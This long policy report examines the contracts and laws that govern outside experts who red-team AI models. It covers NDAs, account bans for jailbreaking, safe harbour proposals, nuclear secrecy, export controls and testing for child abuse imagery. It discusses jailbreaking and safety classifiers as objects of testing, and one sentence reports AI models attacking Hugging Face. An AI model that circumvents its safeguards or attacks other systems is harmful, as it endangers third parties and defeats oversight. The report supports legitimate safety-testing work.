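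Another proposal is to let developers remove only hazardous information. None of the redactions Sato described covers information that is obviously hazardous, so OpenAI would have had to justify them or leave the text in. But a developer that couldn't protect its trade secrets would probably share less. A more realistic contract would allow redactions for hazards and trade secrets but guarantee the expert's right to publish her overall conclusion. This would put METR's informal understanding with OpenAI into writing.

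Someone would still have to check that the developer wasn't using these exceptions to hide embarrassing results. Anthropic has tried one way of doing this with its own risk reports. It gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). It shared an unredacted report again the following spring, and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) discusses the redactions as well as the report's argument. An outside body could check an individual expert's findings in the same way and tell readers whether the missing parts mattered.

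Reviewers can publish critical conclusions under such arrangements. In May, METR (2026) used non-public material to review Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little catastrophic risk from automating research and development. METR published its conclusion that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this claim. It has since reviewed two sections of Anthropic's next risk report.

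### Warning a government

A guaranteed right to take her warning to a government would be more useful to the virologist than a right to publish it. She could give officials the full details without giving them to potential attackers or to OpenAI's competitors. Developers could add a sentence to the NDA that permits confidential reports to named agencies. OpenAI's policy on raising concerns already allows something close to this, but the expert has to know that the policy exists and trust it over the contract.

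The expert can't rely on the developer to pass the warning on. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it has no written policy requiring it to notify outside authorities when a model exceeds its threshold for unacceptable risk. Google DeepMind said that it aims to share relevant information with governments if a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, subject to conditions such as confidentiality.

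According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), draft EU rules would let the European Commission examine a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and give it all the access that the developer's employees have. Officials could investigate without asking a tester to break her contract, though they would still need a reason to do so. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* also describes duties to report serious incidents to regulators, within two days in some cases, but a worrying test result may not count as an incident if nobody has been harmed.

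Whistleblower policies give outside experts some further protection. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all told the Future of Life Institute that their policies protect contractors and academic partners from retaliation. OpenAI names the California Attorney General's hotline as a place to report potentially catastrophic safety problems or breaches of the state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. But a company can change its policy, and OpenAI does not explain in its own whether the act itself protects an outside contractor.

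EU law is clearer about outsiders. As OpenAI summarises it, the EU's whistleblower directive protects contractors, subcontractors and suppliers as well as employees. It protects disclosures to the press only in limited circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act in time or the whistleblower reasonably believes the public is in imminent danger. The virologist might meet that test if OpenAI were about to release a model that could help someone spread a dangerous virus, but she would have to judge this before speaking, and a court might later disagree.

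Even good legal protection may not help much against the retaliation an occasional tester is most likely to face, which is not being invited back. OpenAI's examples of retaliation include dismissal, demotion and harassment, which mainly affect employees. A virologist who works a few hours a year would find it hard to prove why she had been left out, because developers choose testers afresh for each project.

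## Can an expert be banned or sued for testing a model?

When a developer invites an expert to test a model, it gives her permission to ask dangerous questions, but that permission probably ends with the project. Suppose that a month after the model's release, the virologist asks the public version the same questions from her own account. Her contract may let her publish the results, but it doesn't necessarily exempt her from the rules for ordinary users. OpenAI might treat her like any other user asking about a dangerous virus.

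A developer could close an expert's account and might, in principle, sue her. An expert who stays within a project she was invited to join runs little risk of either, because the developer has authorised the work. A dispute with her would more likely be about confidentiality. Uninvited testers have no such permission, which matters for recruitment because OpenAI's bounties look for experience in red teaming or related fields, and public models are the easiest place to learn red teaming.

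### Usage policies and account bans

A usage policy lists what people may not do with a model, and anyone who breaks it also breaks the terms of service, the contract that every user accepts. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the rules of seven AI companies. Six (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta and Midjourney) prohibited common forms of testing such as jailbreaking. Cohere allowed such testing on certain conditions.

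The companies wrote these rules to deter misuse, but honest testers break them too. A virologist can't find out whether a model will help with a dangerous virus unless she asks it to. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a 2025 policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), noted that the rules barred researchers from jailbreaking ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini even to look for threats to US national security.

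An uninvited tester of dangerous capabilities is therefore almost certain to break the usage policy, though the company may not act on it. Longpre and colleagues found that OpenAI was often lax about enforcement. But they also knew of cases where OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended researchers' accounts during public-interest work, with Midjourney suspending the most. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so it is unclear how many suspensions there were or whether any involved questions about weapons.

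The case they do describe is about copyright. Reid Southen, an artist and one of the paper's authors, reported with Gary Marcus that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended the account used for the research, without warning or explanation. Such suspensions can quickly cost a researcher hundreds of dollars in lost fees, and opening a new account is difficult when the company has also blocked the researcher's credit card and email address.

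A ban can also interrupt unrelated work. Many researchers use the same account for several projects, and the possibility of losing it over a few risky questions is a plausible reason not to start testing.

### Could the company sue?

The simplest claim against a tester is breach of contract, because she accepted terms of service that prohibit certain questions and then asked them. But a company would find it much easier to close her account than to prove that her questions had cost it money. Longpre and colleagues warn that developers could take legal action over such breaches, but they describe no case of a developer suing an AI tester.

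The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, is a less certain basis for a lawsuit. It lets a company sue someone who accesses a computer without authorisation or exceeds the access they have. A tester who types questions into her own account has authorised access, so the company would have to argue that her forbidden questions exceeded it. Longpre and colleagues think developers could try this, but note that the law is complicated when the "attack" is a prompt.

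OpenAI made a similar accusation when The New York Times sued it for copyright infringement. The company asked the court to dismiss the case and alleged that the newspaper's research on its model amounted to hacking. This was a defence against a lawsuit, so it is poor evidence that OpenAI would sue a scientist. But it suggests that a developer may describe testing as hacking when the results are used against it.

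Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. A jailbreak does circumvent a technical measure, but a biological safety filter is meant to prevent harmful answers, not to guard a copyrighted work, so a Section 1201 claim against the virologist looks weak. It might be stronger against someone who had extracted copyrighted text from a model. Longpre and colleagues mention no AI developer that has used Section 1201 against a tester, though the law hampered security researchers enough that they sought an exemption.

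The US copyright exemption for good-faith security research is narrow. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), by disclose.io, a project that encourages organisations to publish rules for people who find security flaws, points out that the exemption gives no defence under other laws, including computer access law. The exemption is also temporary. The US Copyright Office reviews it every three years and was taking comments on its renewal until 28 September 2026.

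### The Justice Department's 2022 policy

In 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors they should decline to charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. The department defined this as accessing a computer solely to test for, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm. The researcher must also use the findings primarily to promote security or safety.

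Someone who jailbreaks a model to expose weak safeguards might meet this definition. A biologist testing the quality of the model's laboratory advice is a poorer fit, because accurate advice isn't obviously a security flaw. Ilona Cohen, chief legal and policy officer of HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, told CyberScoop that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". HackerOne had pressed the department for guidance on AI, according to *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*.

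The policy gives limited protection even to a tester who clearly meets the definition. As disclose.io notes, the policy states that nobody may rely on it to create an enforceable right. It is also an instruction to prosecutors, so it doesn't stop a company from suing a tester or closing their account.

### What Longpre and colleagues found in 2024

The study's 23 authors came from universities including MIT, Princeton and Stanford and from organisations such as EleutherAI. They examined each company's published policies, its access programmes for researchers and its procedures for penalising users. They considered only models that were already public and did not cover invited testing before release.

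| Company | Protection for testers in early 2024 | Gave users some reason for enforcement? | Offered an appeal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security research and academic research on model safety | No | Yes |
| Google | None | Yes | No |
| Anthropic | Security research, at the company's sole discretion | No | No |
| Inflection | None | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Privacy and security flaws in Llama 2, at the company's sole discretion | No | No |
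| Midjourney | None | No | Yes |
| Cohere | Stress tests, if testers reported harmful outputs immediately | No | No |

OpenAI added academic safety research to its protections in January 2024, after reading a draft of the paper. Longpre and colleagues considered this the closest any of the companies came to full legal protection, though they thought it left some doubt about which activities it covered. They had also emailed OpenAI to ask whether its usage policy made exceptions for research, but received no answer.

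The paper also reports what its authors and their colleagues experienced as testers. Many researchers waited for others to go first and then copied whatever those people had got away with. Researchers had an incentive to study milder problems, such as harmless prompt attacks instead of dangerous ones. Others were unsure what they could safely publish and might share a finding only with close contacts. People also had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI made it easier to join the company's research programmes.

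Some researchers avoided the problem by testing Meta's Llama models, which they could download and run on their own computers without an account that Meta could suspend. Researchers can still do this with models whose developers publish the weights, but testing those models can't show what a company's private models will do.

In a talk later that year, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre (2024) said that researchers without connections to the leading AI companies feared losing their accounts and, perhaps, their chances of getting jobs at those companies. The fear about jobs could also affect invited experts who hope to work for a developer.

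This evidence comes from informal discussions with people who had chosen to do safety research. The authors acknowledge that this sample was skewed. It left out people who had stayed away from the field, so it can't show how many experts the rules deterred. Social media research offers better evidence of deterrence. Longpre and colleagues cite a 2023 Ars Technica article reporting that more than 100 researchers said they had stopped studying X for fear that Elon Musk might sue them. AI testers may react the same way, but the article didn't cover them.

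### The legal and technical safe harbours

Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies make two promises to people who test public models in good faith. One, a legal safe harbour, is a promise not to take legal action against them. The company would treat their research as authorised under the computer-access law, bring no claim under the DMCA, and waive any terms of service that forbid the testing. If someone else sued a tester, the company would make it known that the research was done in good faith.

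A technical safe harbour is a company's promise to make all reasonable efforts not to penalise testers' accounts. It is needed alongside the legal promise because a company could agree never to sue the virologist and still suspend her account. The company would also offer an access programme with an independent review of proposals, let suspended researchers appeal, and restore the accounts of those who had acted in good faith. It could not refuse a project merely because the results might harm its interests.

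In return, testers would have to follow rules borrowed from computer security:

- test only the systems that the company has listed
- report any flaw promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days
- avoid disrupting the service or harming its users
- leave other people's data alone, and stop and report at once if a flaw exposes it

Under these terms, an uninvited tester could often publish sooner than an invited expert who has signed a two-year confidentiality agreement. But the 90-day period makes more sense for software than for biology. A company can usually fix a software flaw before the details become public, whereas a dangerous laboratory method stays dangerous even after the company stops the model from revealing it. A safe harbour for biological testing would need a separate rule letting the expert report the failure publicly but withhold the method.

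The promises bind only the company that makes them, and they don't protect testers from criminal law, including the laws on weapons information and illegal images. They also don't require the company to switch off its safeguards, so the virologist could avoid a ban and still get only refusals. To measure what the model can do, she would still need an invitation and, probably, a helpful-only version.

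In July 2023 leading AI developers promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report problems. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 calling for a safe harbour. That June, *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) repeated the call and accused AI companies of implicitly threatening to ban independent researchers who reveal safety flaws. By February 2025, according to Stanford HAI, none of the major developers offered comprehensive protection to outsiders who find and report problems.

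### HackerOne's framework

On 20 January 2026 HackerOne launched the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard set of promises that its customers can adopt. According to HackerOne's announcement, a company that adopts it agrees to recognise good-faith AI research as authorised, take no legal action over it, and grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service. The company also agrees to support researchers if a third party pursues a claim over authorised work. It can display a badge on its HackerOne page so that testers know the promises apply.

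This is close to the legal safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed, and CyberScoop reported that it was meant for people who study AI safety and unexpected model behaviour as well as conventional security researchers. A shared text also means testers don't have to interpret a different set of promises for every company.

SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026) explains that the framework covers only AI systems that the adopting company owns or controls. If a hospital adopted it for a chatbot built on another company's model, the hospital could promise not to sue, but it could hardly promise that the model's developer wouldn't close the tester's account. HackerOne also tells customers that adopting a safe harbour doesn't change the scope of their programmes, so a company could display the badge while leaving questions about biological weapons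 out of scope.

SiliconANGLE named no AI developer among the framework's adopters at launch, and the commitments it listed did not include an independent appeal against account bans. A virologist would have to check whether the developer had adopted the framework, whether the developer's programme covered biology, and what would happen to her account.

Developers also have their own policies. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic's responsible disclosure policy protects people who test its information systems solely to find a reportable vulnerability. They may do only what is necessary to prove that the flaw exists, and must coordinate with Anthropic before disclosing it. Those terms suit someone who has found a way into a customer database, but they give little help to a biologist who needs to ask 50 questions to judge how capable a model is, since one harmful answer might already prove that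 the safeguards had failed.

### What the state AI bills leave out

US state laws on advanced AI could have given testers firmer protection than a company's promise, but disclose.io found no safe harbour for researchers in any of the ten bills it reviewed in August 2026. The bills came from seven states, and versions had become law in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. None of the bills made researchers liable for anything. Several used the phrase "good faith", but only about statements by developers or whistleblowing by employees.

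The review mainly concerned security specialists who use an AI model to test other computer systems, not people who test the model itself. Its findings on good faith apply to both groups, because none of the good-faith clauses covered independent testing. Some bills have passages on evaluating a model, but disclose.io reads them as referring to the developer's own tests.

disclose.io also argues that the laws could make developers stricter. The laws require large developers to plan for catastrophic risks, and most of the bills name cyberattacks among them. The thresholds are very high: in California, for example, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. But a developer can't tell from one prompt whether a user is working towards a disaster of that size, so it may block whole categories of questions. disclose.io calls this an inference and notes that no state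 law orders developers to filter prompts.

After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face's own investigators tried to analyse the intrusion with commercial AI models. The providers' safeguards blocked them, even though their work was urgent and legitimate, and they finished it with a model they could run themselves.

Connecticut's law comes closest to recognising legitimate testing. It defines a cyberattack as access without authorisation or beyond what was authorised, so a test that the system's owner has approved isn't an attack. But a developer could still treat the tester as a misuser. disclose.io therefore wants each law to state that developers need not restrict or monitor good-faith security research on systems the user is allowed to test. A company's lawyers could cite that statement when deciding to allow the work, though it would have to be broader to help a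 biologist who tests the model itself.

### Could misusers pose as researchers?

The main objection to a safe harbour is that someone trying to make a weapon could claim to be testing the model, and a promise not to ban testers might give him more time to get answers. Longpre and colleagues accept that their proposal needs to engage more with counterarguments like this.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) shows how hard it can be to judge a user's purpose. It describes five cases in which people used the company's Claude models for biology that could support weapons development. In one, a platform gave dozens of life scientists hidden access to Claude from countries where Anthropic offers no service. One user sought help with a grant application for work at a military research institute, which would modify the chikungunya virus in ways that could affect its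 spread and its ability to evade immunity.

Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about how bird flu adapts to mammals. A third user had it draft, in about an hour, an application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The other two cases involved venoms and toxins, which can yield medicines as well as poisons.

All this work had possible peaceful uses. Research on bird flu could help scientists recognise a dangerous natural strain early, but it could also help someone create a dangerous strain. Anthropic banned the accounts but said that the users were working scientists and that it did "not assert that they intended harm". It withheld the names of the users and their institutions because identifying them might put them in danger.

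Anthropic could justify the bans without determining the users' intent because all five cases involved evading its regional restrictions. It gave this as the reason for banning the accounts in the two toxin cases. It also treated attempts to hide the purpose of the work as a warning sign. A scientist who openly tests Claude from a country where it is available would not raise those suspicions, though her questions might look much like those of the banned users.

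These cases are weak evidence against a safe harbour. Anthropic does not describe any of the five users as testing its models. The users would also have failed Longpre and colleagues' conditions, because they concealed what they were doing and did not report flaws to the company. But the cases show that a respectable employer is not enough to establish a harmless purpose. The bird flu researcher worked in what Anthropic called a credible institutional context, and both toxin projects had links to state research programmes.

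The bans also failed to keep some users out. The operator of the hidden platform regained access within days and was soon using subscriptions under new identities. An honest academic would be much less likely to buy a false identity after a suspension, so strict enforcement may remove the testers who would report a flaw while only delaying the people who want to exploit it.

Even so, the objection is stronger for biology than for most other subjects. Longpre and colleagues argue that a safe harbour wouldn't help misusers, because it would protect only people who had followed the rules and could justify their conduct afterwards, in court if necessary. This argument works reasonably well for lawsuits but less well for account access, because someone who has already obtained dangerous instructions can keep them after losing the account. They could even report the jailbreak, as the rules require,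 and still have the instructions.

### Vetting, independent review and appeals

One reply is to vet testers before they begin. Longpre and colleagues suggest that companies let universities, non-profits or government bodies decide who gets access. Each organisation would have its own access keys, so the developer could trace any misuse to the organisation responsible. Meta has used a similar arrangement for research on its social media data, with the University of Michigan as the intermediary. Longpre and colleagues propose starting with the US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a government programme that already shares AI developers' computing credits with researchers.

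Anthropic similarly concluded from its five cases that the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users. Andy Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense now at the Council on Strategic Risks, also called for restricting such tools to trusted researchers, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Both were talking about using AI for biology, but the checks on trusted users could also identify people who want to test it.

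Vetting would probably favour people at well-known institutions, much as OpenAI's recruitment already does. A developer could also choose only friendly organisations as partners, so that access would again depend on personal invitation. disclose.io wants companies to publish what "vetted" means so that people without an institutional affiliation can qualify. Draft guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, advises developers to offer a safe harbour and support vetted outside researchers.

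Longpre and colleagues also sketch a system for people who test from their own accounts. A researcher would register in advance, giving her affiliation, access key, topics and timetable. If the company's monitoring flagged her account, staff could look up the registration and check whether she belonged to a recognised institution, whether her questions matched her plan, and whether she had broken the rules on disclosure. The company could suspend an unregistered account as usual.

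If the company suspended a registered researcher, she could appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, and might get a decision within about 30 days. The company could also ask her department whether it supported her work. When the questions are about weapons, it makes sense to suspend the account before hearing the appeal. Losing access for a month is a serious nuisance for an honest virologist, but leaving a suspicious account open that long could be much worse.

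An independent reviewer would also limit the company's power to decide who is acting in good faith. In 2024 both Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" over that question, so a tester could follow every published rule and still lose her protection. Longpre and colleagues thought the most important condition of a legal safe harbour was removing this discretion. A company would still need to be able to act quickly on information it couldn't share with the tester, such as signs that the same person was running several false accounts. It could show that evidence to the reviewer in confidence.

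## Can the testing itself break laws on weapons, secrets or illegal material?

No promise from a developer can excuse the virologist from criminal law, even while she is working under the developer's own contract.

The legal risk depends on the subject. Laws against biological and chemical weapons mostly punish people who make weapons or help others make them, so an expert who questions a model and grades its answers faces little risk. Testing a model's nuclear knowledge is riskier, because US law restricts the information itself. The best evidence that the law stops testers concerns images of child sexual abuse, which raise a similar legal problem.

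### Nuclear information that is secret from the start

Government information usually becomes secret only when an official classifies it, but Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists, unless the government has declassified it. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, Restricted Data includes information about how to design, make or use nuclear weapons and how to produce the nuclear material inside them. Zhang and Henderson, in *AI “Born Secret”?*, point out that the rule applies even to someone who works out such information alone. In 1976 a Princeton undergraduate, John Aristotle Phillips, designed a nuclear weapon on paper from public sources, and the government classified his work.

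The act makes it a crime to communicate Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States, or with reason to believe someone will use it to do so. An honest tester has no such intent, but "reason to believe" is a lower standard. In 1979 the government sued The Progressive magazine to stop it from publishing Howard Morland's article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which he had pieced together from interviews and public information. The judge granted a preliminary injunction. As Zhang and Henderson read the decision, once he accepted that the article could cause harm, he more or less assumed the magazine had reason to believe it would. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no appeals court ruled on the question.

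Zhang and Henderson apply this reasoning to AI developers, arguing that a model that combines public facts into instructions for a bomb may well be communicating Restricted Data, and that a company that has warned of this risk would struggle to claim ignorance. A prosecutor could make the same argument against a physicist who tries to get weapon designs out of a model. The physicist could reply that he reported the designs only to a company that wanted to suppress them. No court has tested either argument.

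The same act also makes it an offence for current and former government employees, members of the armed forces and contractors to knowingly pass Restricted Data to someone they have reason to believe is not authorised to receive it. The prosecution doesn't have to prove intent to cause harm. The maximum penalty is a fine of $12,500, several times what most GPT-4 testers earned.

### Why a former weapons scientist may be unable to answer

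Suppose a model gives eight different answers to a question about weapon design in eight attempts, and nobody at the company developing it knows which to believe. The company asks a physicist who used to design warheads to check them. If he marks one as correct, he has given the company the secret, even though the model wrote the answer. He also gives away information if he marks one as wrong, because that narrows the choice to seven.

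He can't solve this by skipping only the sensitive questions, because the gaps would show the company where the secrets are. The US Energy Department has a "no comment" policy for much the same reason. It bars people with authorised access to Restricted Data from confirming the accuracy of classified information, even after it has become public.

The physicist would still have to protect classified information after giving up his clearance, because the standard US non-disclosure agreement for people with access to it binds them for life unless the government releases them in writing. If he is unsure whether something is classified, he has to check with an authorised official before disclosing it. The agreement also entitles the government to any money he makes from an unauthorised disclosure, which would presumably include his testing fee. Britain's Official Secrets Act 1989 makes it a crime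 for former officials and government contractors to make damaging disclosures about defence without authority.

These rules give experts a strong reason to decline, especially those best able to judge the models' answers. But the evidence for this is the rules themselves, not statements from scientists who have refused.

A developer could hire a physicist who has never had a security clearance. He would have no official secrets to confirm, but he couldn't say whether the model was right with as much authority as a physicist who had held one. This may not matter for some questions. Amazon accepted people with decades of technical work at a nuclear reactor as graders for the nuclear scenario in its uplift study, and they could judge parts of a plot without knowing how a warhead works.

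### How Anthropic and the US government tested for nuclear risks

In April 2024, Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for the US nuclear stockpile. The partners took Claude to the government's own specialists instead of asking people with nuclear secrets to advise a private company. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, the NNSA tested Claude 3 Sonnet and then Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. In such an environment, a specialist can mark an answer as correct because everyone who sees the mark is cleared to know.

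Anthropic told Axios that it planned to share the pilot's findings with scientific laboratories and other organisations, but it did not disclose them. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether either model gave useful help with a weapon.

After a year of red teaming, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a classification level that let Anthropic receive it and use it outside the secure setting. Anthropic then built a classifier from it, a program that labels conversations automatically.

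The NNSA had to protect its secrets and Anthropic its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on synthetic prompts. Anthropic generated hundreds of harmful and harmless prompts from the agency's examples and ran them through the classifier. The NNSA checked whether the scores matched the expected labels, and Anthropic refined the classifier and repeated the process.

Anthropic reported that the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. These are the company's own preliminary figures, and they are less reassuring than they look. Since every error was a missed harmful prompt, the percentages imply that about 73% of the test set was harmful:

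(100 − 96.2) ÷ (100 − 94.8) = 3.8 ÷ 5.2 ≈ 0.73

Nearly all real conversations are harmless, but if the test had 300 prompts, only about 80 of them were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations would have a good chance of flagging none of those 80, but it would raise 10,000 false alarms in a million harmless conversations.

Once Anthropic began monitoring a share of Claude's traffic, the classifier did raise false alarms on some conversations about events in the Middle East. A second tool, which reviews flagged conversations together, classified them as harmless. Anthropic says the classifier also flagged the company's own red teamers, who were writing deliberately alarming prompts and didn't know it was running. This was a fair blind test, but a real weapon-maker would probably be more discreet. The synthetic prompts also came from the NNSA's examples, so they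 may not show how the classifier handles an approach the agency hadn't thought of.

The project let the NNSA's specialists test a model without revealing secrets, but the retired physicist would still need the government's permission to take part. Zhang and Henderson add that private talks with the government may work for a handful of large developers, but smaller ones will need a clear procedure. They want the government to publish guidance on when a model raises questions about nuclear secrecy and how developers should test for this.

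### Export controls on what an expert tells a developer

Under the US Export Administration Regulations, telling a foreign national about controlled technology counts as exporting it to that person's country, even if both people are in the United States. The rule doesn't apply to permanent residents. In biology, controlled technology includes certain information needed to develop or produce listed pathogens and toxins. An American virologist could therefore break the rules by explaining a controlled method to an engineer on a work visa.

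The regulations exempt published information and fundamental research, but neither exemption suits this work well. Developers want outside experts partly for knowledge that nobody has written down. Fundamental research means work that scientists ordinarily publish and for which they have accepted no proprietary restrictions, so a virologist who needs the developer's approval to publish might lose that exemption.

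Much of what a tester says would still fall outside the export rules, because general advice about a failed experiment is not usually specific to a controlled pathogen. Whether she needs a licence also depends on the other person's country, and she may not know the nationality of everyone who will read her report. A tester acting in good faith could plausibly break the rules by accident. Criminal penalties apply only to wilful violations, but the Commerce Department can impose civil penalties without proving intent. It is untested whether typing controlled technology into a model that people abroad later use counts as an export.

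Other controls cover technical help. US rules bar Americans from knowingly supporting a foreign nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programme, even with freely available information. Americans may also need the Energy Department's permission to help foreign civil nuclear programmes. Britain restricts technical assistance abroad when the person giving it knows it is for weapons of mass destruction. These rules are unlikely to affect an expert who helps an American developer find and block dangerous answers. Someone invited to test a model for a foreign developer would have more reason to consult a lawyer.

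### US and UK weapons laws

The main weapons statutes are less of a problem for testers than export controls, as the table shows.

| Law | What it forbids | State of mind | Does it reach a good-faith tester? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US biological weapons statute | Making or possessing a biological agent for use as a weapon, or helping a foreign state or organisation to do so | Knowledge, with a weapons purpose | Very unlikely |
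| US chemical weapons statute | Making, possessing or using a chemical weapon, or helping someone else to do so | Knowledge; peaceful purposes are exempt | Very unlikely |
| US ban on teaching weapon-making | Teaching or distributing information on making or using a weapon of mass destruction | Intent that it serve a violent federal crime, or knowledge that the recipient plans one | Very unlikely |
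| UK Biological Weapons Act 1974 and Chemical Weapons Act 1996 | Developing, producing or possessing such weapons | Depends largely on whether the purpose is peaceful | Very unlikely for work on text |
| UK Terrorism Act 2000, section 54 | Giving instruction in making or using chemical, biological or nuclear weapons | No terrorist purpose required, but a wholly non-terrorist purpose is a defence | Possibly, but the defence should apply |
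| UK Terrorism Act 2000, section 58 | Recording, possessing or viewing online information likely to be useful to a terrorist | Knowing what kind of information it is | Possibly, but a reasonable excuse is a defence |

Section 58 is the most troublesome for a British tester. If she saves a helpful-only model's good instructions for spreading a virus, she has a record that a terrorist might find useful. Prosecutors would not need to show that she sympathised with terrorism. Parliament amended the section in 2019 to make clear that academic research and journalism count as reasonable excuses. A scientist paid by an AI company might not be doing academic research, but the list of excuses is not exhaustive and hers seems a good one. No court has yet decided how the section applies to paid model testing.

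The legal risk grows if a tester checks the model's advice in a laboratory. US law allows people to possess biological agents for genuine research, and British law has a similar exception for peaceful purposes. Neither exception would obviously excuse someone who built a working weapon to find out whether the model was right. This is another reason to rely on proxy tasks.

### When a successful test creates an illegal image

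If a tester gets an image generator to depict child sexual abuse, the image may be illegal as soon as it is generated, whereas a written answer about a virus is not itself a weapon.

In Britain, the Protection of Children Act 1978 prohibits making, distributing and showing indecent photographs of children, and the Criminal Justice Act 1988 prohibits possessing them. Mondaq's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* explains that Parliament extended the 1978 act in 1994 to computer-made images that look like photographs, even if no real child is involved. It is a crime to make such an image deliberately, knowing what it is likely to show. A tester who writes a prompt to see whether the safeguards will fail is in roughly that position, and a good motive alone does not protect her.

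US law is less uniform. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that wholly synthetic images are protected speech unless they are obscene or depict an identifiable child. Obscenity depends partly on community standards and on whether the work has serious scientific or other value. A tester can't apply that standard to an image until she has already made it.

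Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe who in the United States may hold illegal images and who may test whether a model produces them. Reporting hotlines such as the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children can hold the images but can't do the testing. Law enforcement agencies can do both, though they may lack the money or expertise. AI developers generally can do neither. Kale and colleagues report that developers either test harmless substitutes or avoid the testing.

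Thorn, a non-profit that builds technology to protect children from sexual abuse, has said publicly that the law limits its work. In an interview for *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025), David Rust-Smith, a senior machine learning engineer at Thorn, acknowledged that staff would do more red teaming and research on particular models if they could, but "there's so much uncertainty around which parts of this are risky". This evidence is unusually direct because it comes from willing specialists explaining why they hold back. However, it concerns an organisation's choice of work, not an individual expert turning down a developer's invitation.

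Thorn suggests that a model able to depict both children and nude adults can combine the two, so researchers test whether models can combine harmless features as a substitute. Kale and colleagues trained image models on blonde people without glasses and on other people with glasses. The models then produced blonde people wearing glasses, though the training images included none. Elissa Redmiles of Georgetown University told Mithani that even after her team removed about 94% of the images of children from a model's training data, the model could still depict a child in glasses. These experiments show that filtering training data may fail, but they can't show whether a finished product would create an illegal image.

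Public documents describe little testing for such material. Kale and colleagues checked 14 widely used image and video generators and found published evaluations of this kind only for OpenAI's two Sora models. Other developers may test without saying so. Anthropic told Mithani that its own experts do such red teaming, but did not explain how.

### Britain's new testing defence

The British government has accepted that the law is an obstacle to testing. In November 2025, Home Office minister Lord Hanson wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025) that companies are "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" when they test whether AI can produce child abuse images. The same was true of extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. The government replaced a narrower provision in the Crime and Policing Bill, for testing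 image generators, with one that covered all this material as well as text such as advice on grooming children.

The bill became the Crime and Policing Act 2026. Section 111 allows the Home Secretary to make regulations that create a defence for people authorised to test whether technology can produce prohibited material. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported that technology firms and child-safety charities would be among those able to test models before release.

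According to the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), Parliament must approve the regulations, but ministers can then authorise each tester without another vote, so that new approvals don't take too long. Ministers can attach safety conditions, charge fees and suspend or withdraw permission. The regulations may also make it a crime, punishable by a fine, for authorised testers to break the conditions.

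Testers can't use the defence yet. Section 111 came into force on 29 June 2026, but it only gives ministers the power to write the regulations, and Mai and colleagues report that the government has not yet put the defence into practice. Researchers who study specialised abuse models will also need the defence against a new offence in the same act. Possessing an AI model optimised to create child abuse images will carry up to five years in prison, according to the UK government factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026).

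The regulations will also have to specify whether the defence covers outside experts, such as a psychologist or former police officer whom an authorised developer hires for a week. If each expert needs separate approval, short projects may not be worth the trouble.

### No equivalent in the United States

The United States has no federal exemption for this kind of testing. Mai and colleagues found none in state law either, but Mithani reports that Arkansas's possession law allows adversarial testing. The disagreement matters little in practice, because a state exemption can't protect testers from federal prosecution.

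Two bills in Congress deal with related problems, but neither would let Thorn or an AI developer test a model. One would create a voluntary framework for removing abuse images from training data and limit the liability of companies that take part, according to congress.wiki's *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025*. It doesn't cover testing a model's outputs. The other would protect cloud companies that store illegal images for law enforcement. It went from the Senate to the House on 21 May 2026, according to BillTrack50's *Safe Cloud Storage Act*.

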